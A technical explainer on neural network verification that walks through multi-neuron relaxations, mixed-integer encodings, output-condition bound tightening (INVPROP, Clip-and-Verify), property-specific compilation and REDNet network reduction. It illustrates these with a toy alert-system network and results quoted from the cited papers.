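Finding 21 fewer counterexamples on the text classifiers is a real drawback. Davis and Wu explain that the method changes the order in which the solver explores cases, so a case containing a counterexample can by chance come later. α,β-CROWN avoids this problem on the tested benchmarks because it first runs a separate attack, which found every counterexample before branch and bound began. The method also gave α,β-CROWN a smaller gain, from 405 proofs to 414 over four benchmarks.

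### Bounding several neurons together

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it can't express that two neurons are never both at the top of their triangles. In the example from Zelazny and colleagues, the two triangles together allow a total of 3. Writing z and z′ for a + b and a − b, and h and h′ for their ReLU values, the joint inequality

h + h′ ≤ (z + z′)/2 + 1

holds for all inputs and brings the maximum down to its true value of 2. Solvers can compute many joint inequalities of this kind, but doing so for every group of neurons takes a long time.

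Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, apply multi-neuron relaxation to only two or three neurons at a time. They select the neurons with a score adapted from methods for choosing splits, because neurons worth splitting usually have loose relaxations. The solver, Marabou, then computes a limit for every on/off combination of the selected neurons and keeps the loosest, which is valid for all of them. Two neurons have 4 combinations of weights to bound, three have 20 and four have 72, so they stop at three. Marabou runs this step only once, before it starts to split, but may select new neurons up to ten times during the step.

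With a limit of almost four hours per query, Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries with the new step and 202 without it. The average time for solved queries fell from 751 seconds to 619, although the two averages cover different sets of queries. A version that computed joint bounds for nearly all the neurons solved only 94, mostly because it ran out of time. On one small benchmark, however, it solved all 36 queries, while the selective version solved 29.

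A single network with eight hidden layers accounted for 65 of the 99 additional queries. None of the tested networks used only ordinary ReLUs, so the size of the benefit for plain ReLU networks is uncertain. Most used leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of turning them into zero.

### Using fewer yes/no variables

Some solvers hand the splitting over to a general program for mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

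```
h ≥ 0      h ≤ u·a
h ≥ z      h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
```

With a = 0, these constraints force h to be 0, and with a = 1 they force h to equal z. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle relaxation. The program can therefore compute bounds from the triangles and split on a when necessary.

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some of these yes/no variables are unnecessary. Suppose all three neurons of the toy network are unstable and the solver is maximising y = −h1 + 3·h2 + h3. Because h1 lowers y, the solver sets h1 to the lowest value that the constraints h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ z1 allow, which is max(0, z1). Only h2 and h3 therefore need a yes/no variable. When the solver minimises y, only h1 needs one. Computing both limits takes three yes/no variables instead of six.

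This works only for the last hidden layer, where each neuron affects the output directly. To extend the benefit to other layers, Xu and colleagues built LayerABS, a solver that goes through the network layer by layer and treats each neuron in turn as a temporary output. This lets the solver treat every hidden layer as the last one, and the resulting tighter bounds make more neurons stable in the layers that follow.

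In tests of the encoding alone on ten sets of 100 queries, the solver settled between one and six more queries per set than with the standard encoding. Average times fell by 10% to 34% excluding queries that timed out, and by 2% to 24% counting those queries at the time limit of 2,000 seconds.

LayerABS timed out on 10% to 25% of queries about six networks that classify digits, while MIPVerify, the tool from Tjeng and colleagues, timed out on 20% to 47%. Most of that advantage seems to come from the layer-by-layer bounds rather than the new encoding, because LayerABS still timed out on only 12% to 26% when Xu and colleagues put the standard encoding back.

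LayerABS also beat β-CROWN, a bound-propagation solver that timed out on 41% to 55% of the same queries. But β-CROWN reported no counterexamples in this test, while LayerABS found 12 on one network alone. Since α,β-CROWN normally uses an attack to search for counterexamples before attempting a proof, the comparison probably understates the current tool's performance. The networks were also small, with at most 1,800 hidden neurons, so these results are weak evidence of how the solvers compare on the larger image networks where bound propagation runs efficiently on GPUs.

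## How does the output condition let a solver rule out more?

Only a counterexample can make a property false, so a solver can ignore every input that provably meets the output condition. It can assume that the condition is broken and work out what this implies for the inputs and the hidden neurons. If the implications contradict each other, no counterexample exists and the property is true.

### The toy property without a split

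For the toy alert system, linear bound propagation gave this upper limit on the score:

y ≤ −0.375·x1 + 2.25·x2 − 1.75

Its maximum of 0.5 was too high to prove the property, so the solver split the third neuron into two cases. But the formula also shows where a counterexample could be. A counterexample has a score above 0, so the right-hand side must be at least 0 there:

2.25·x2 ≥ 0.375·x1 + 1.75

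Since x1 is at least 6, the right-hand side is at least 4, and x2 must be at least 1.78. Since x2 is at most 2, the left-hand side is at most 4.5, and x1 can be at most 7.33. Every counterexample must therefore lie in this box:

```
6    ≤ x1 ≤ 7.33
1.78 ≤ x2 ≤ 2
```

The box covers less than 4% of the original region. Inside it, z3 ranges from 0.56 to 2.33, so the third neuron is always on and the solver no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The score is exactly 3·x2 − 7, which is at most −1. A counterexample would need a score above 0, so none exists, and the solver has proved the property without splitting.

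The new limits hold only for counterexamples. For example, the third neuron is off at (6, 0), which is in the designers' region. The solver can ignore that point because the score there is provably negative, but it could not reuse "the third neuron is always on" for a different output condition.

### Dropping classes that cannot win

The simplest use of the output condition applies to classifiers, where the property usually requires the true class to score highest. The solver from Tjeng and colleagues computes a lower and an upper limit on each class's score over the input region. If one class's upper limit is no higher than another's lower limit, the first class can never score above the second, and the solver drops it. The following ranges, for an image of a 7, are invented:

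| Digit | 7 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Highest possible score | 10.2 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

The 2 and the 3 can never reach 5.5, so only the 9 could still outscore the 7. The solver can also rule out one wrong class by comparing it with another. If the 1 never scored above 3.5, it would always score below the 9, so any image on which the 1 outscored the 7 would also be a counterexample for the 9.

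Each remaining class needs a yes/no variable in the mixed-integer program, so dropping classes makes the query smaller. It also saves time beforehand, because the solver stops tightening the bounds of any class it has dropped.

On the five digit-recognition networks from the previous section, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the solver dropped an average of 6.87, 6.57, 4.77, 3.14 and 0 of the nine wrong digits. The network for which it dropped none was also the slowest to verify. But verification was not always faster when the solver dropped more digits. Queries about the network with an average of 6.87 took more than 12 times as long as those about the network with an average of 4.77.

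Larger input regions widen the score ranges, so the solver can rule out fewer classes. For small convolutional networks trained and tested on pixel changes up to a set limit, the average number of classes ruled out fell from 6.57 at a limit of 0.1 to 5.84 at 0.2, 4.57 at 0.3 and 2.67 at 0.4.

Comparing separate ranges also ignores that the scores depend on the same hidden neurons. In the invented example, the score ranges for 7 and 9 overlap, but 7 might still score higher than 9 on every image in the region. A bound on the margin between the two scores could prove this.

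### Working backwards with linear programs

In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used the output condition to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons throughout a network. They studied Decima, a neural network that decides which task a computing cluster should run next. Their main property was that users cannot get their jobs scheduled sooner by overstating how much work the jobs involve. Decima has about 140 layers when written out as an ordinary sequence, and bounds that start from the inputs become very loose over that many layers.

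Their method, a form of backward abstract interpretation, alternates between two directions:

1. A forward pass computes a range for each neuron from the input region.
2. A backward pass starts from the broken output condition. For each neuron, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values that are compatible with the later layers and the broken condition.
3. If the two passes give a neuron ranges that don't overlap, the property is true. Otherwise, the next forward pass starts from the narrower ranges.

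In one worked example, the forward pass bounds a neuron's value between −0.1 and 1, while a counterexample would require a value between −7.5 and −1.5. These ranges don't overlap, so no counterexample exists, which proves the property without any search.

The tool used a mixed-integer solver for queries that the passes did not settle. The forward pass and this solver settled 233 of 298 queries about Decima with a time limit of one hour. Adding one backward pass raised the number to 270. Repeating the passes until no more neurons became stable raised it only to 275, and on the larger job sets the average time for a solved query rose from 206 to 324 seconds.

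Wu and colleagues also tested the passes without the mixed-integer solver, on queries that let users overstate their jobs by less. The forward pass alone proved none of the 298 properties, adding one backward pass proved 105, and repeating the passes proved 119. On 200 queries about digit classifiers, the corresponding numbers were 55, 95 and 102, so the benefit is not limited to very deep networks.

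Solving the linear programs takes the most computation. Wu and colleagues could solve the programs for one layer in parallel, but a network with 10,000 neurons still needs 20,000 programs per backward pass.

### INVPROP: a multiplier instead of a linear program

Fast bound-propagation tools originally used the output condition only at the end, to check whether the final bound was good enough. They bound each layer using the layers before it, so a hidden neuron's bounds don't take the rest of the network into account. This works well for a small ball around an image, where the input ranges already restrict the hidden neurons, but badly when the input region is very large.

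*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, a method that uses the output condition in bound propagation without linear programs. A preimage is the set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. If those outputs are the ones that break a condition, the preimage is the set of counterexamples.

The method gives the output condition a multiplier, γ, which can be any number from zero upwards. Suppose the solver wants a lower limit on z3 in the toy network, for counterexamples only. Since y is positive at every counterexample, subtracting γ·y from z3 can't increase it. The minimum of

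z3 − γ·y

over the whole region is therefore a valid lower limit on z3 at every counterexample. Replacing y with its upper limit can only lower the result further, so the bound stays valid:

(1 + 0.375·γ)·x1 + (2 − 2.25·γ)·x2 − 9 + 1.75·γ

The choice of γ determines how useful the limit is:

| γ | Lower limit on z3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.889 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0 |

With γ = 0, the output condition has no effect on the limit. At γ = 8/9, x2 cancels out and the limit rises to 0.56, which is enough to show that the third neuron is on. A larger γ lowers the limit again. INVPROP improves γ step by step with gradient ascent, the same kind of optimisation that trains neural networks. It can stop at any point, because every non-negative γ gives a valid limit.

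Existing tools can do this because z3 − γ·y can be computed by a slightly larger network, with an extra connection from the hidden neuron to the output. Bound propagation already handles such networks.

Kotha and colleagues give an example in which neither the input range nor the output condition narrows a neuron's range much by itself. The input x lies between −2 and 2, the output is max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1), and the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The input range limits the first neuron's input, x, to between −2 and 2, while the output condition and later layers limit it only to at most 1.02. Used together, they show that x lies between 0 and 0.01, because a negative x would make the output less than 1, and otherwise the output is 2x + 1. This range is about 300 times narrower than the overlap of the two separate ranges.

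### Why one pass is not enough

In ordinary bound propagation, each layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers, so one pass from input to output is enough. With INVPROP, a hidden neuron's bounds also depend on later layers, whose bounds depend on that neuron. Tightening one bound can help tighten the others, so the method goes through the network repeatedly.

A stricter version of the toy property shows this. Suppose the score must be at most −0.9. A counterexample now only needs a score above −0.9, so the first round rules out less:

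```
                 x1               x2               z3
first round      6 to 9.73        1.38 to 2        −0.24 to 4.73
second round     6 to 7.70        1.97 to 2         0.94 to 2.70
```

After the first round the third neuron is still unstable, but its range has shrunk from between −3 and 5 to between −0.24 and 4.73. The triangle relaxation is now much tighter and gives a new upper limit on the score:

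y ≤ −0.049·x1 + 2.902·x2 − 6.326

The second row shows the result of requiring this limit to be at least −0.9. The neuron is then always on and the score is at most −1, which again contradicts the assumption.

Kotha and colleagues tested repeated tightening on a simulated moving object, described by its position and speed. They asked which states would lead it into an obstacle ten steps later. Repeated tightening shrank the ranges in one hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude, and the volume of the computed set of dangerous states by about four orders of magnitude.

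### What INVPROP gained

INVPROP's largest gains were on this kind of control problem. For the ten-step question, INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute a set with 1.46 times the volume of the true set. The earlier tool ReBreach-LP took 43 seconds, and its set had about 4,000 times the true volume. For a simulated drone with six state variables, INVPROP's set was more than 250 times smaller than ReBreach-LP's best, and computing it took about a third of the time.

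The gains for image classifiers were much smaller. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested 50 images on each of four digit networks. The number of proofs rose from 149 to 154. The average time fell on three networks, most sharply from 5.4 to 1.0 seconds, but rose from 6.7 to 8.7 seconds on the fourth. DeepSRGR, an earlier tool that used the output condition with linear programs, had proved 133, with average times between 13 minutes and two and a half hours.

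The difference between the two applications probably comes from their input regions. In the control problems the inputs can be any valid state, so almost all the useful information comes from the output condition. A small ball around an image already gives fairly tight bounds, so the output condition can tighten them less.

On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 348 of 464 properties within four seconds each, without tightening the bounds on any hidden layer. It proved 48 of the remaining 116 within five minutes. Adding INVPROP let it prove six more and sped up almost all the others that it could settle.

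For this network, Kotha and colleagues applied the output condition only to the last two hidden layers. The computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, while the computation for ordinary bound propagation grows linearly.

### Clip-and-Verify

Calculating the bounds on hidden neurons takes even more computation in branch and bound, because a search can involve millions of subproblems (the cases it creates by splitting). Most solvers therefore calculate these bounds once, at the start, and then improve only the bound on the output. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tightening the hidden-neuron bounds in every subproblem without repeating the full calculation. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

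Relaxed clipping, which produced the small box in the toy example, takes less computation than the other procedure. A direct formula turns each linear constraint on the inputs into a new limit for each input. To limit one input, the solver sets all the others to whichever ends of their ranges make the constraint easiest to satisfy. The result is the smallest box that contains every point of the old box that satisfies the constraint.

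The solver then uses the new box to tighten the bounds on all the hidden neurons. It already has linear formulas that bound each neuron in terms of the inputs, and these remain valid on a smaller box, so it only has to evaluate them again. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the formulas can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the old ones on the new box takes 0.3 seconds.

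Complete clipping avoids the loss of precision that comes from drawing a box around the points that satisfy the constraint. In the toy network, these points form a triangle that fills only half of the small box. The maximum of z1 is 3.56 over the box but 3.33 over the triangle. Complete clipping finds the value of 3.33 by using a multiplier, as INVPROP does.

With one constraint, the solver can find the best multiplier exactly, without gradient ascent. Plotted against the multiplier, the limit is made of straight segments, and its slope changes only where an input's coefficient changes sign. In the calculation for z3, a sign change happened at γ = 8/9. The solver sorts these points and picks the one where the limit peaks, which takes roughly n·log n steps for n inputs.

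With several constraints, the solver adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with Gurobi, a leading commercial optimisation program, which they limited to ten steps per problem. Their method took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

Adjusting one multiplier at a time can miss what constraints imply together. Suppose x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 2, with x1 + x2 ≤ 2 and x1 ≤ x2. Adding the two constraints shows that x1 is at most 1. But neither constraint alone lowers the upper limit of 2, so relaxed clipping leaves the box unchanged, and complete clipping can also fail to tighten it. The bounds are still valid but looser than necessary.

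### Where the constraints come from

Both procedures need linear constraints on the inputs, which branch and bound already produces. When a solver splits the input region, it computes a linear bound on the output in each part. If the bound proves the condition for only some of the inputs in a part, most solvers keep the whole part and split it again. Clip-and-Verify keeps only the inputs for which the condition is still unproved.

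Splitting first and clipping afterwards works better. In the toy example, clipping the whole region gives x2 ≥ 1.78. If the solver first splits at x1 = 7, clipping gives the stricter limit x2 ≥ 1.94 in the half with larger distances and still gives x2 ≥ 1.78 in the other half.

When a solver splits neurons instead, each choice of "on" or "off" also restricts the inputs. If the third toy neuron is off, then x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 9, which lowers the upper limit on x1 to 9 and on x2 to 1.5. In deeper layers the exact restriction is not linear, so the solver uses the neuron's linear upper or lower limit. Each further split adds another constraint.

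Complete clipping of every neuron would still be slow in a large network, so Zhou and colleagues apply it only to the neurons that BaBSR, the splitting estimate, ranks highest. The other neurons benefit only from the smaller box.

### Fewer subproblems, but not always less time

Zhou and colleagues tested three benchmarks on which solvers usually split the inputs. "Relaxed" in the table means relaxed clipping after each split, and times are totals for the proved properties:

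| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time, no clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft networks | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

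On the controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On the computer-systems networks, it left only 7% fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, possibly on different hardware, so the comparison between the two kinds of clipping is more reliable.

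Clipping added only one proof across these benchmarks, on the aircraft networks. It helped more on harder problems, such as proving that a controller stabilises a simulated drone over a large range of starting states. α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish that proof within the three-day limit. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours, and complete clipping took 22 despite doing more work per subproblem. For a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

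Zhou and colleagues also tested clipping on image networks, where the solver splits neurons. On four competition benchmarks, clipping raised the number of proofs from 334 to 351 with β-CROWN, and from 347 to 366 with BICCOS, a stronger method that learns cuts during the search. For a vision transformer, a type of image network that does not rely only on ReLUs, clipping halved the average time and raised the share of proved properties from 59% to 61%. Because the constraints in these tests came from the neuron splits, the results support clipping as a technique but aren't evidence about the output condition.

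### When the condition rules out little

The output condition lets a solver rule out more only if the current bounds already prove the condition for part of the region. Suppose the toy system's designers had required a score of at most −6. The upper limit from the triangle relaxation never falls below −5.5 in the region, so every point remains a possible counterexample and clipping removes nothing. This property is false and easy to refute, since the point (8, 1) scores −4.

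A true property can cause the same difficulty if the bounds are loose. In a deep network, the limit on the output may allow a violation at every input, so the solver has to split before the condition can exclude anything. On easy queries, by contrast, the solver can finish before extra tightening saves more time than it takes. Wu and colleagues found that the forward pass alone was faster on some easy queries, and that the backward pass clearly helped only with time limits above about 100 seconds.

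Conditions that can be violated in several ways need more care. If a digit classifier must answer "7", the solver can narrow its search for one case by assuming that 9 scores higher than 7, but it can't assume that all nine other digits do so at once. Zhou and colleagues write that when a property requires several inequalities, the solver can use the linear limits from all of them. This is safe only if the solver applies each limit just to its own case. Otherwise, it could discard an input that breaks only one inequality. The object-detection benchmark suited INVPROP because its violations were conjunctions, meaning that all the inequalities had to hold at once.

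Handling each case separately repeats much of the work. Wu and colleagues reduced this repetition for Decima, which scores every task with the same small network. A violation occurs if any task in the dishonest user's job gets the highest score. Suppose the small network's input lies between −2 and 2 for one task, −1 and 3 for another, and 3 and 5 for a third. The solver first checks a single made-up task whose input ranges from −2 to 5. If that task can never get the highest score, none of the three real tasks can either.

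If the check fails, the solver removes the task whose removal shrinks the combined range most, here the third, and checks that task separately. On 66 queries with ten jobs and at least four such tasks, this settled the same number of queries in about half the time. In a few queries the combined checks kept failing, so the solver examined most tasks individually and saved no time.

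## Why build the property into the translation instead of adding it afterwards?

General optimisation programs cannot read a neural network directly, so they need an encoding, which is the network rewritten as constraints. A property-independent encoding covers all valid inputs, and the user adds each property's conditions later. Property-specific compilation uses the property's input region or output condition while producing the encoding. Both encodings describe the same network, but solving can take hundreds of times longer if the user adds the region after the translation.

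### Where the encoding's constants come from

In the mixed-integer encoding introduced earlier, each unstable neuron h = max(0, z) has a yes/no variable a, which is 0 for "off" and 1 for "on". Besides h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, the encoding needs two upper limits on h:

```
h ≤ C·a
h ≤ z + D·(1 − a)
```

The upper line caps h at 0 when a = 0, and the lower line caps it at z when a = 1. In the opposite state, each line must not rule out any value h can take, and this determines the constants. When a = 1, the upper line becomes h ≤ C, and h can be as high as the neuron's upper bound u, so C must be at least u. When a = 0, the lower line becomes h ≤ z + D. It must allow h = 0 even when z is at its lower bound l, so D must be at least −l. The smallest safe constants are therefore C = u and D = −l.

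Constants that are too small make the encoding unsound. The third toy neuron reaches 5 in the "far and slow" region, so C = 4 would remove the corner (10, 2) from the query, along with any counterexample there.

Constants that are too large do no harm as long as a is exactly 0 or 1. But the solver starts with a relaxation in which a can take any value in between, and there the highest permitted h is

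C·(z + D) / (C + D)

This is the sloping side of the triangle relaxation if C and D are the neuron's bounds. Raising either constant raises the line, so the solver has to consider more values that the network can't produce.

Tjeng and colleagues encode the highest of several class scores in the same way. Each score sᵢ gets a yes/no variable aᵢ, exactly one of which is 1, and the maximum m satisfies m ≥ sᵢ and

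m ≤ sᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·(highest upper limit among the other scores − lower limit of sᵢ)

If one score lies between 4.0 and 8.4 and another between 0.5 and 5.1, the constants are 5.1 − 4.0 = 1.1 and 8.4 − 0.5 = 7.9. Both are calculated from the score limits, so they also depend on the input region.

### The toy network, translated twice

The toy alert system accepts distances and closing speeds from 0 to 10, and its property concerns only distances from 6 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 2. The table compares an encoding made for all valid inputs, with the property's limits on x1 and x2 added afterwards, and an encoding made for the region:

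| | Region added afterwards | Region used from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on z1 | −12 to 8 | 2 to 8 (always on) |
| Bounds on z2 | −7 to 13 | −7 to −1 (always off) |
| Bounds on z3 | −9 to 21 | −3 to 5 |
| Yes/no variables | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum score in the relaxation | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| True maximum score | −1 | −1 |

Both relaxations reach their maximum at (6, 2), where the true ReLU values are 2, 0 and 1. With the constants for all valid inputs, the relaxation allows h2 to be 3.9 and h3 to be 7, so the score can reach −2 + 11.7 + 7 = 16.7. The second neuron is off throughout the region, but its constants are still based on a maximum of 13.

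The two encodings are logically equivalent on the region. Once every yes/no variable is 0 or 1, they allow exactly the same inputs and scores, so a complete solver reaches the same answer with either. They differ in how much searching that takes. With the region used from the start, the solver needs three linear programs: one for the relaxation and one for each state of the third neuron. With the region added afterwards, it needs five if it splits the second neuron first:

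```
no split                          at most 16.7
second on                         impossible in the region
second off                        at most 5
second off, third off             at most −2.5
second off, third on              at most −1
```

If it splits the third neuron first, it needs seven, because it has to rule out "second on" twice. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, this duplication can multiply at every level of the search.

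Some older encodings use one constant, the larger of −l and u, for both lines. This raises the maximum in the relaxation from 16.7 to 27 if the region is added after the translation, and from 0.5 to 1 if it is built into the translation.

Knowing the region also allows constraints that a property-independent encoding cannot contain. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the ReLU constraints are the tightest possible only if nothing is known about z beyond its bounds. If z is a weighted sum of values with known limits, tighter constraints exist. For the third toy neuron, one of them is

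h3 ≤ x1 − 6 + 0.5·x2

The right-hand side is never negative in the region, because x1 is at least 6. It exceeds z3 by 3 − 1.5·x2, which is also never negative, because x2 is at most 2. With this constraint, the score is at most 1.5·x2 − 4, which is at most −1. This bound equals the score's true maximum and proves the property without splitting. The constraint can be false outside the region. At (4, 2), for example, it would require h3 ≤ −1.

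### Using the direction of the output condition

The output condition can also affect the encoding. In Xu and colleagues' encoding, described earlier, the toy network's first neuron needs no yes/no variable when the solver maximises the score.

This approach still needs a separate variable for each unstable neuron in earlier layers. Xu and colleagues prove that a complete method cannot use fewer variables than theirs unless P = NP. A smaller region can still reduce the number of variables by making more neurons stable.

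For the last hidden layer, the worst-case number of combinations for computing both limits of one output is

2^(number of positive weights) + 2^(number of negative weights)

where only the weights of unstable neurons count. With 20 such neurons, an even split gives 2,048 combinations, while 20 weights of the same sign give 1,048,577. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest balanced signs as a design principle, but they say they have no experimental evidence that balanced networks are easier to verify.

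The paper's measured time savings of 10% to 34% might be different with separate constants for the two lines. The paper uses a single constant for both lines in the standard encoding, and does the same in its own encoding for the neurons that keep a yes/no variable. The comparison is fair, but it starts from a looser relaxation than the one Tjeng and colleagues use.

### What the delay costs on a real network

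Tjeng and colleagues used an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, to measure the effect of adding the region late. They had compared their solver on paper with four earlier mixed-integer verifiers. None of those had public code, so they switched off the features of their own solver that the earlier verifiers lacked. The network classified handwritten digits and had 4,804 ReLUs, and each query allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1.

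In the late version, they computed all bounds as if the input could be any valid image. Only then did they add the constraint that it had to be close to the original. Times are averages per query in seconds, and a node is one linear program solved during the search:

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Mean nodes | Median nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
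| Linear programs for every bound, without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Region added after the bounds | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 65 | 0.47% |
| One constant instead of two | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 105 | 3.00% |

Adding the region late made solving about 700 times slower and the whole query 16 times slower, not counting the one-off 3,593 seconds spent computing the bounds that all queries shared. Sharing the bounds saved about two seconds per query, but the extra search took far longer than that. With the full method, more than 95% of queries needed no search.

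The single-constant version was even slower, mainly because computing the bounds took over an hour per query. The linear programs that bound later layers include the constraints of earlier ones, so loose constants probably slow the computation at every layer. At that speed, all 10,000 test images would take about a year and a half, so the results in this row probably come from a smaller sample.

The ablation used only one network, and that network is well suited to using the region early. It is the small network from the earlier comparison, whose training tightened the provable bounds for pixel changes of up to 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found that its number of unstable neurons rose sharply once the permitted change exceeded 0.102, while two other networks showed no such jump. The factor of 700 could be much smaller for a network with ordinary training, because more of its neurons would remain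 unstable even when the region is used early.

The late version probably also could not rule out wrong digits in advance, since almost any digit can have the highest output for some valid image. The ablation does not separate this effect from that of the ReLU constants.

### Could the solver recover the loss by itself?

Commercial solvers simplify the constraints before searching, a step called presolve. One objection to building the property into the translation is that presolve could work out the tighter constants from the input limits, so the order of translation wouldn't matter.

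For the toy network, the objection is right. Presolve can calculate from x1 ≥ 6 and x2 ≤ 2 that z2 is at most −1. Setting a2 to 1 would then require h2 ≤ −1, which contradicts h2 ≥ 0, so a2 must be 0. Similar steps fix a1 at 1 and reduce the third neuron's constants to 3 and 5, which makes the late encoding the same as the early one.

Deeper networks are harder because presolve typically passes limits from one constraint to the next, much as interval arithmetic does, and these limits get looser with every layer. The linear programs that Tjeng and colleagues use take all the earlier layers into account at once.

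Their ablation also happens to test the objection. They used Gurobi 7.5.2, which runs presolve by default, and they don't report turning it off. The late encoding still took 56.47 seconds to solve on a machine with eight virtual processors, so presolve did not recover most of the loss in that version of the program.

They also ran the full method with two free solvers. The average time rose from 3.52 seconds with Gurobi to 18.92 with Cbc and 35.78 with GLPK. Adding the region late slowed the method more than switching from Gurobi to GLPK did, raising the time to 57.96 seconds.

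Gurobi 7.5.2 dates from 2017, and newer versions may recover more. Xu and colleagues used Gurobi 11, but both encodings they compared took the region into account, so their experiments don't show whether it recovers more. A solver could in principle recompute every constant with linear programs once it is given the region, but that would be property-specific compilation inside the solver and would take about as long as doing it beforehand.

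### Removing stable neurons from the network

Knowing the input region early can also benefit tools other than mixed-integer programs. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) compute bounds on the input region and then remove the stable neurons. This produces a smaller network, called REDNet, that any solver can read.

An always-off neuron contributes nothing, so they delete it. An always-on neuron passes its sum on unchanged, so several of them in one layer act together as a single linear function. Suppose a layer has k always-on neurons. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and constants that produce their sums from the previous layer's values v, and let W₂ be the weights that carry their values to the next layer. Their joint contribution to the next layer is

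W₂·(W₁·v + b₁) = (W₂·W₁)·v + W₂·b₁

The matrix W₂·W₁ has one row for each neuron in the next layer, so if that layer has n neurons, n merged neurons can replace the k original ones. For example, ten merged neurons can replace 200 always-on neurons that feed ten outputs.

Zhong and colleagues start with the last hidden layer, because the output layer after it is usually small. Each earlier layer then feeds a layer that has already shrunk.

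REDNet passes the merged values through ReLUs, which keeps the network in the ordinary layered form. Sending them straight to the next layer without a ReLU would need a connection that skips a layer, and some solvers can't read such networks. Because a ReLU turns negative values into zero, REDNet first adds a constant that keeps the value non-negative on the whole region, then subtracts it in the next layer.

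In the toy network, the second neuron disappears. The first contributes −x1 + x2 + 2 to the score, which lies between −8 and −2 in the region, so the constant is 8:

```
m  = max(0, −x1 + x2 + 10)
h3 = max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 9)
y  = m + h3 − 8
```

At (8, 1) this gives 3 + 1 − 8 = −4, the same as the original network. For the near, fast vehicle at (2, 6), it gives 11, while the original gives 26. The reduced network matches the original only inside the region, so it is unsuitable for inputs outside that region.

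Zhong and colleagues prove that the two networks give identical outputs for every input in the region if the arithmetic is exact. Their program uses floating-point numbers, so small rounding differences remain.

### Ten times smaller, but only 1.5 times faster

Zhong and colleagues tested 12 image networks with about 30 properties each, leaving out properties known to be false. The reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLUs, and each took between 0.14 and 3.5 seconds to produce. The reduction ranged from 1.5 to 40 times and was less than threefold for five of the 12 networks.

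The speedup was much smaller. α,β-CROWN ran 1.52 times faster on average and proved 346 properties instead of 335 within five minutes each. PRIMA, an incomplete solver that bounds several neurons jointly, ran 1.99 times faster. A selection of the networks shows how loosely size and speed are connected:

| Network | ReLUs before | ReLUs after | Speedup, α,β-CROWN | Speedup, PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
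| Digits, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Photographs, wide convolutional | 6,244 | 567 | 1.14 | 5.27 |
| Photographs, residual | 14,436 | 7,607 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 1.66 | 4.69 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 2.52 | no proofs before |

The main reason is probably that REDNet removes only stable neurons, which branch and bound never splits. It keeps all the unstable neurons, which cause the exponential growth. Each case in the search takes less computation, but the number of cases doesn't necessarily fall.

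How much computation a smaller network saves depends on the solver. PRIMA's bounding method takes time proportional to the cube of the layer width, so narrower layers make it much faster. α,β-CROWN carries a fixed number of output constraints back to the input, and the hidden neurons only affect how many variables appear in them. This explains how shrinking the wide convolutional network elevenfold could speed up PRIMA by a factor of five but α,β-CROWN by only 14%.

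Zhong and colleagues give two more reasons. REDNet turns convolutional layers, which reuse a small set of weights across the image, into fully connected layers, which can be slower to compute. The new structure also changes the estimates that guide splitting, so the solver may search in a different order.

Part of the benefit is compatibility rather than speed. VeriNet, another complete solver, proved 102 properties on the reduced networks and 81 on the originals. Of the 21 extra proofs, 18 came from two networks that VeriNet could not read in their original form.

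### Merging neurons that are only similar

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, go further and remove neurons that are nearly constant on the region. If several neurons stay within a tolerance δ of the same value, the method deletes them and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer's constant term, which becomes an interval. The reduced network outputs a range of values for each input, and this range always includes the original network's output.

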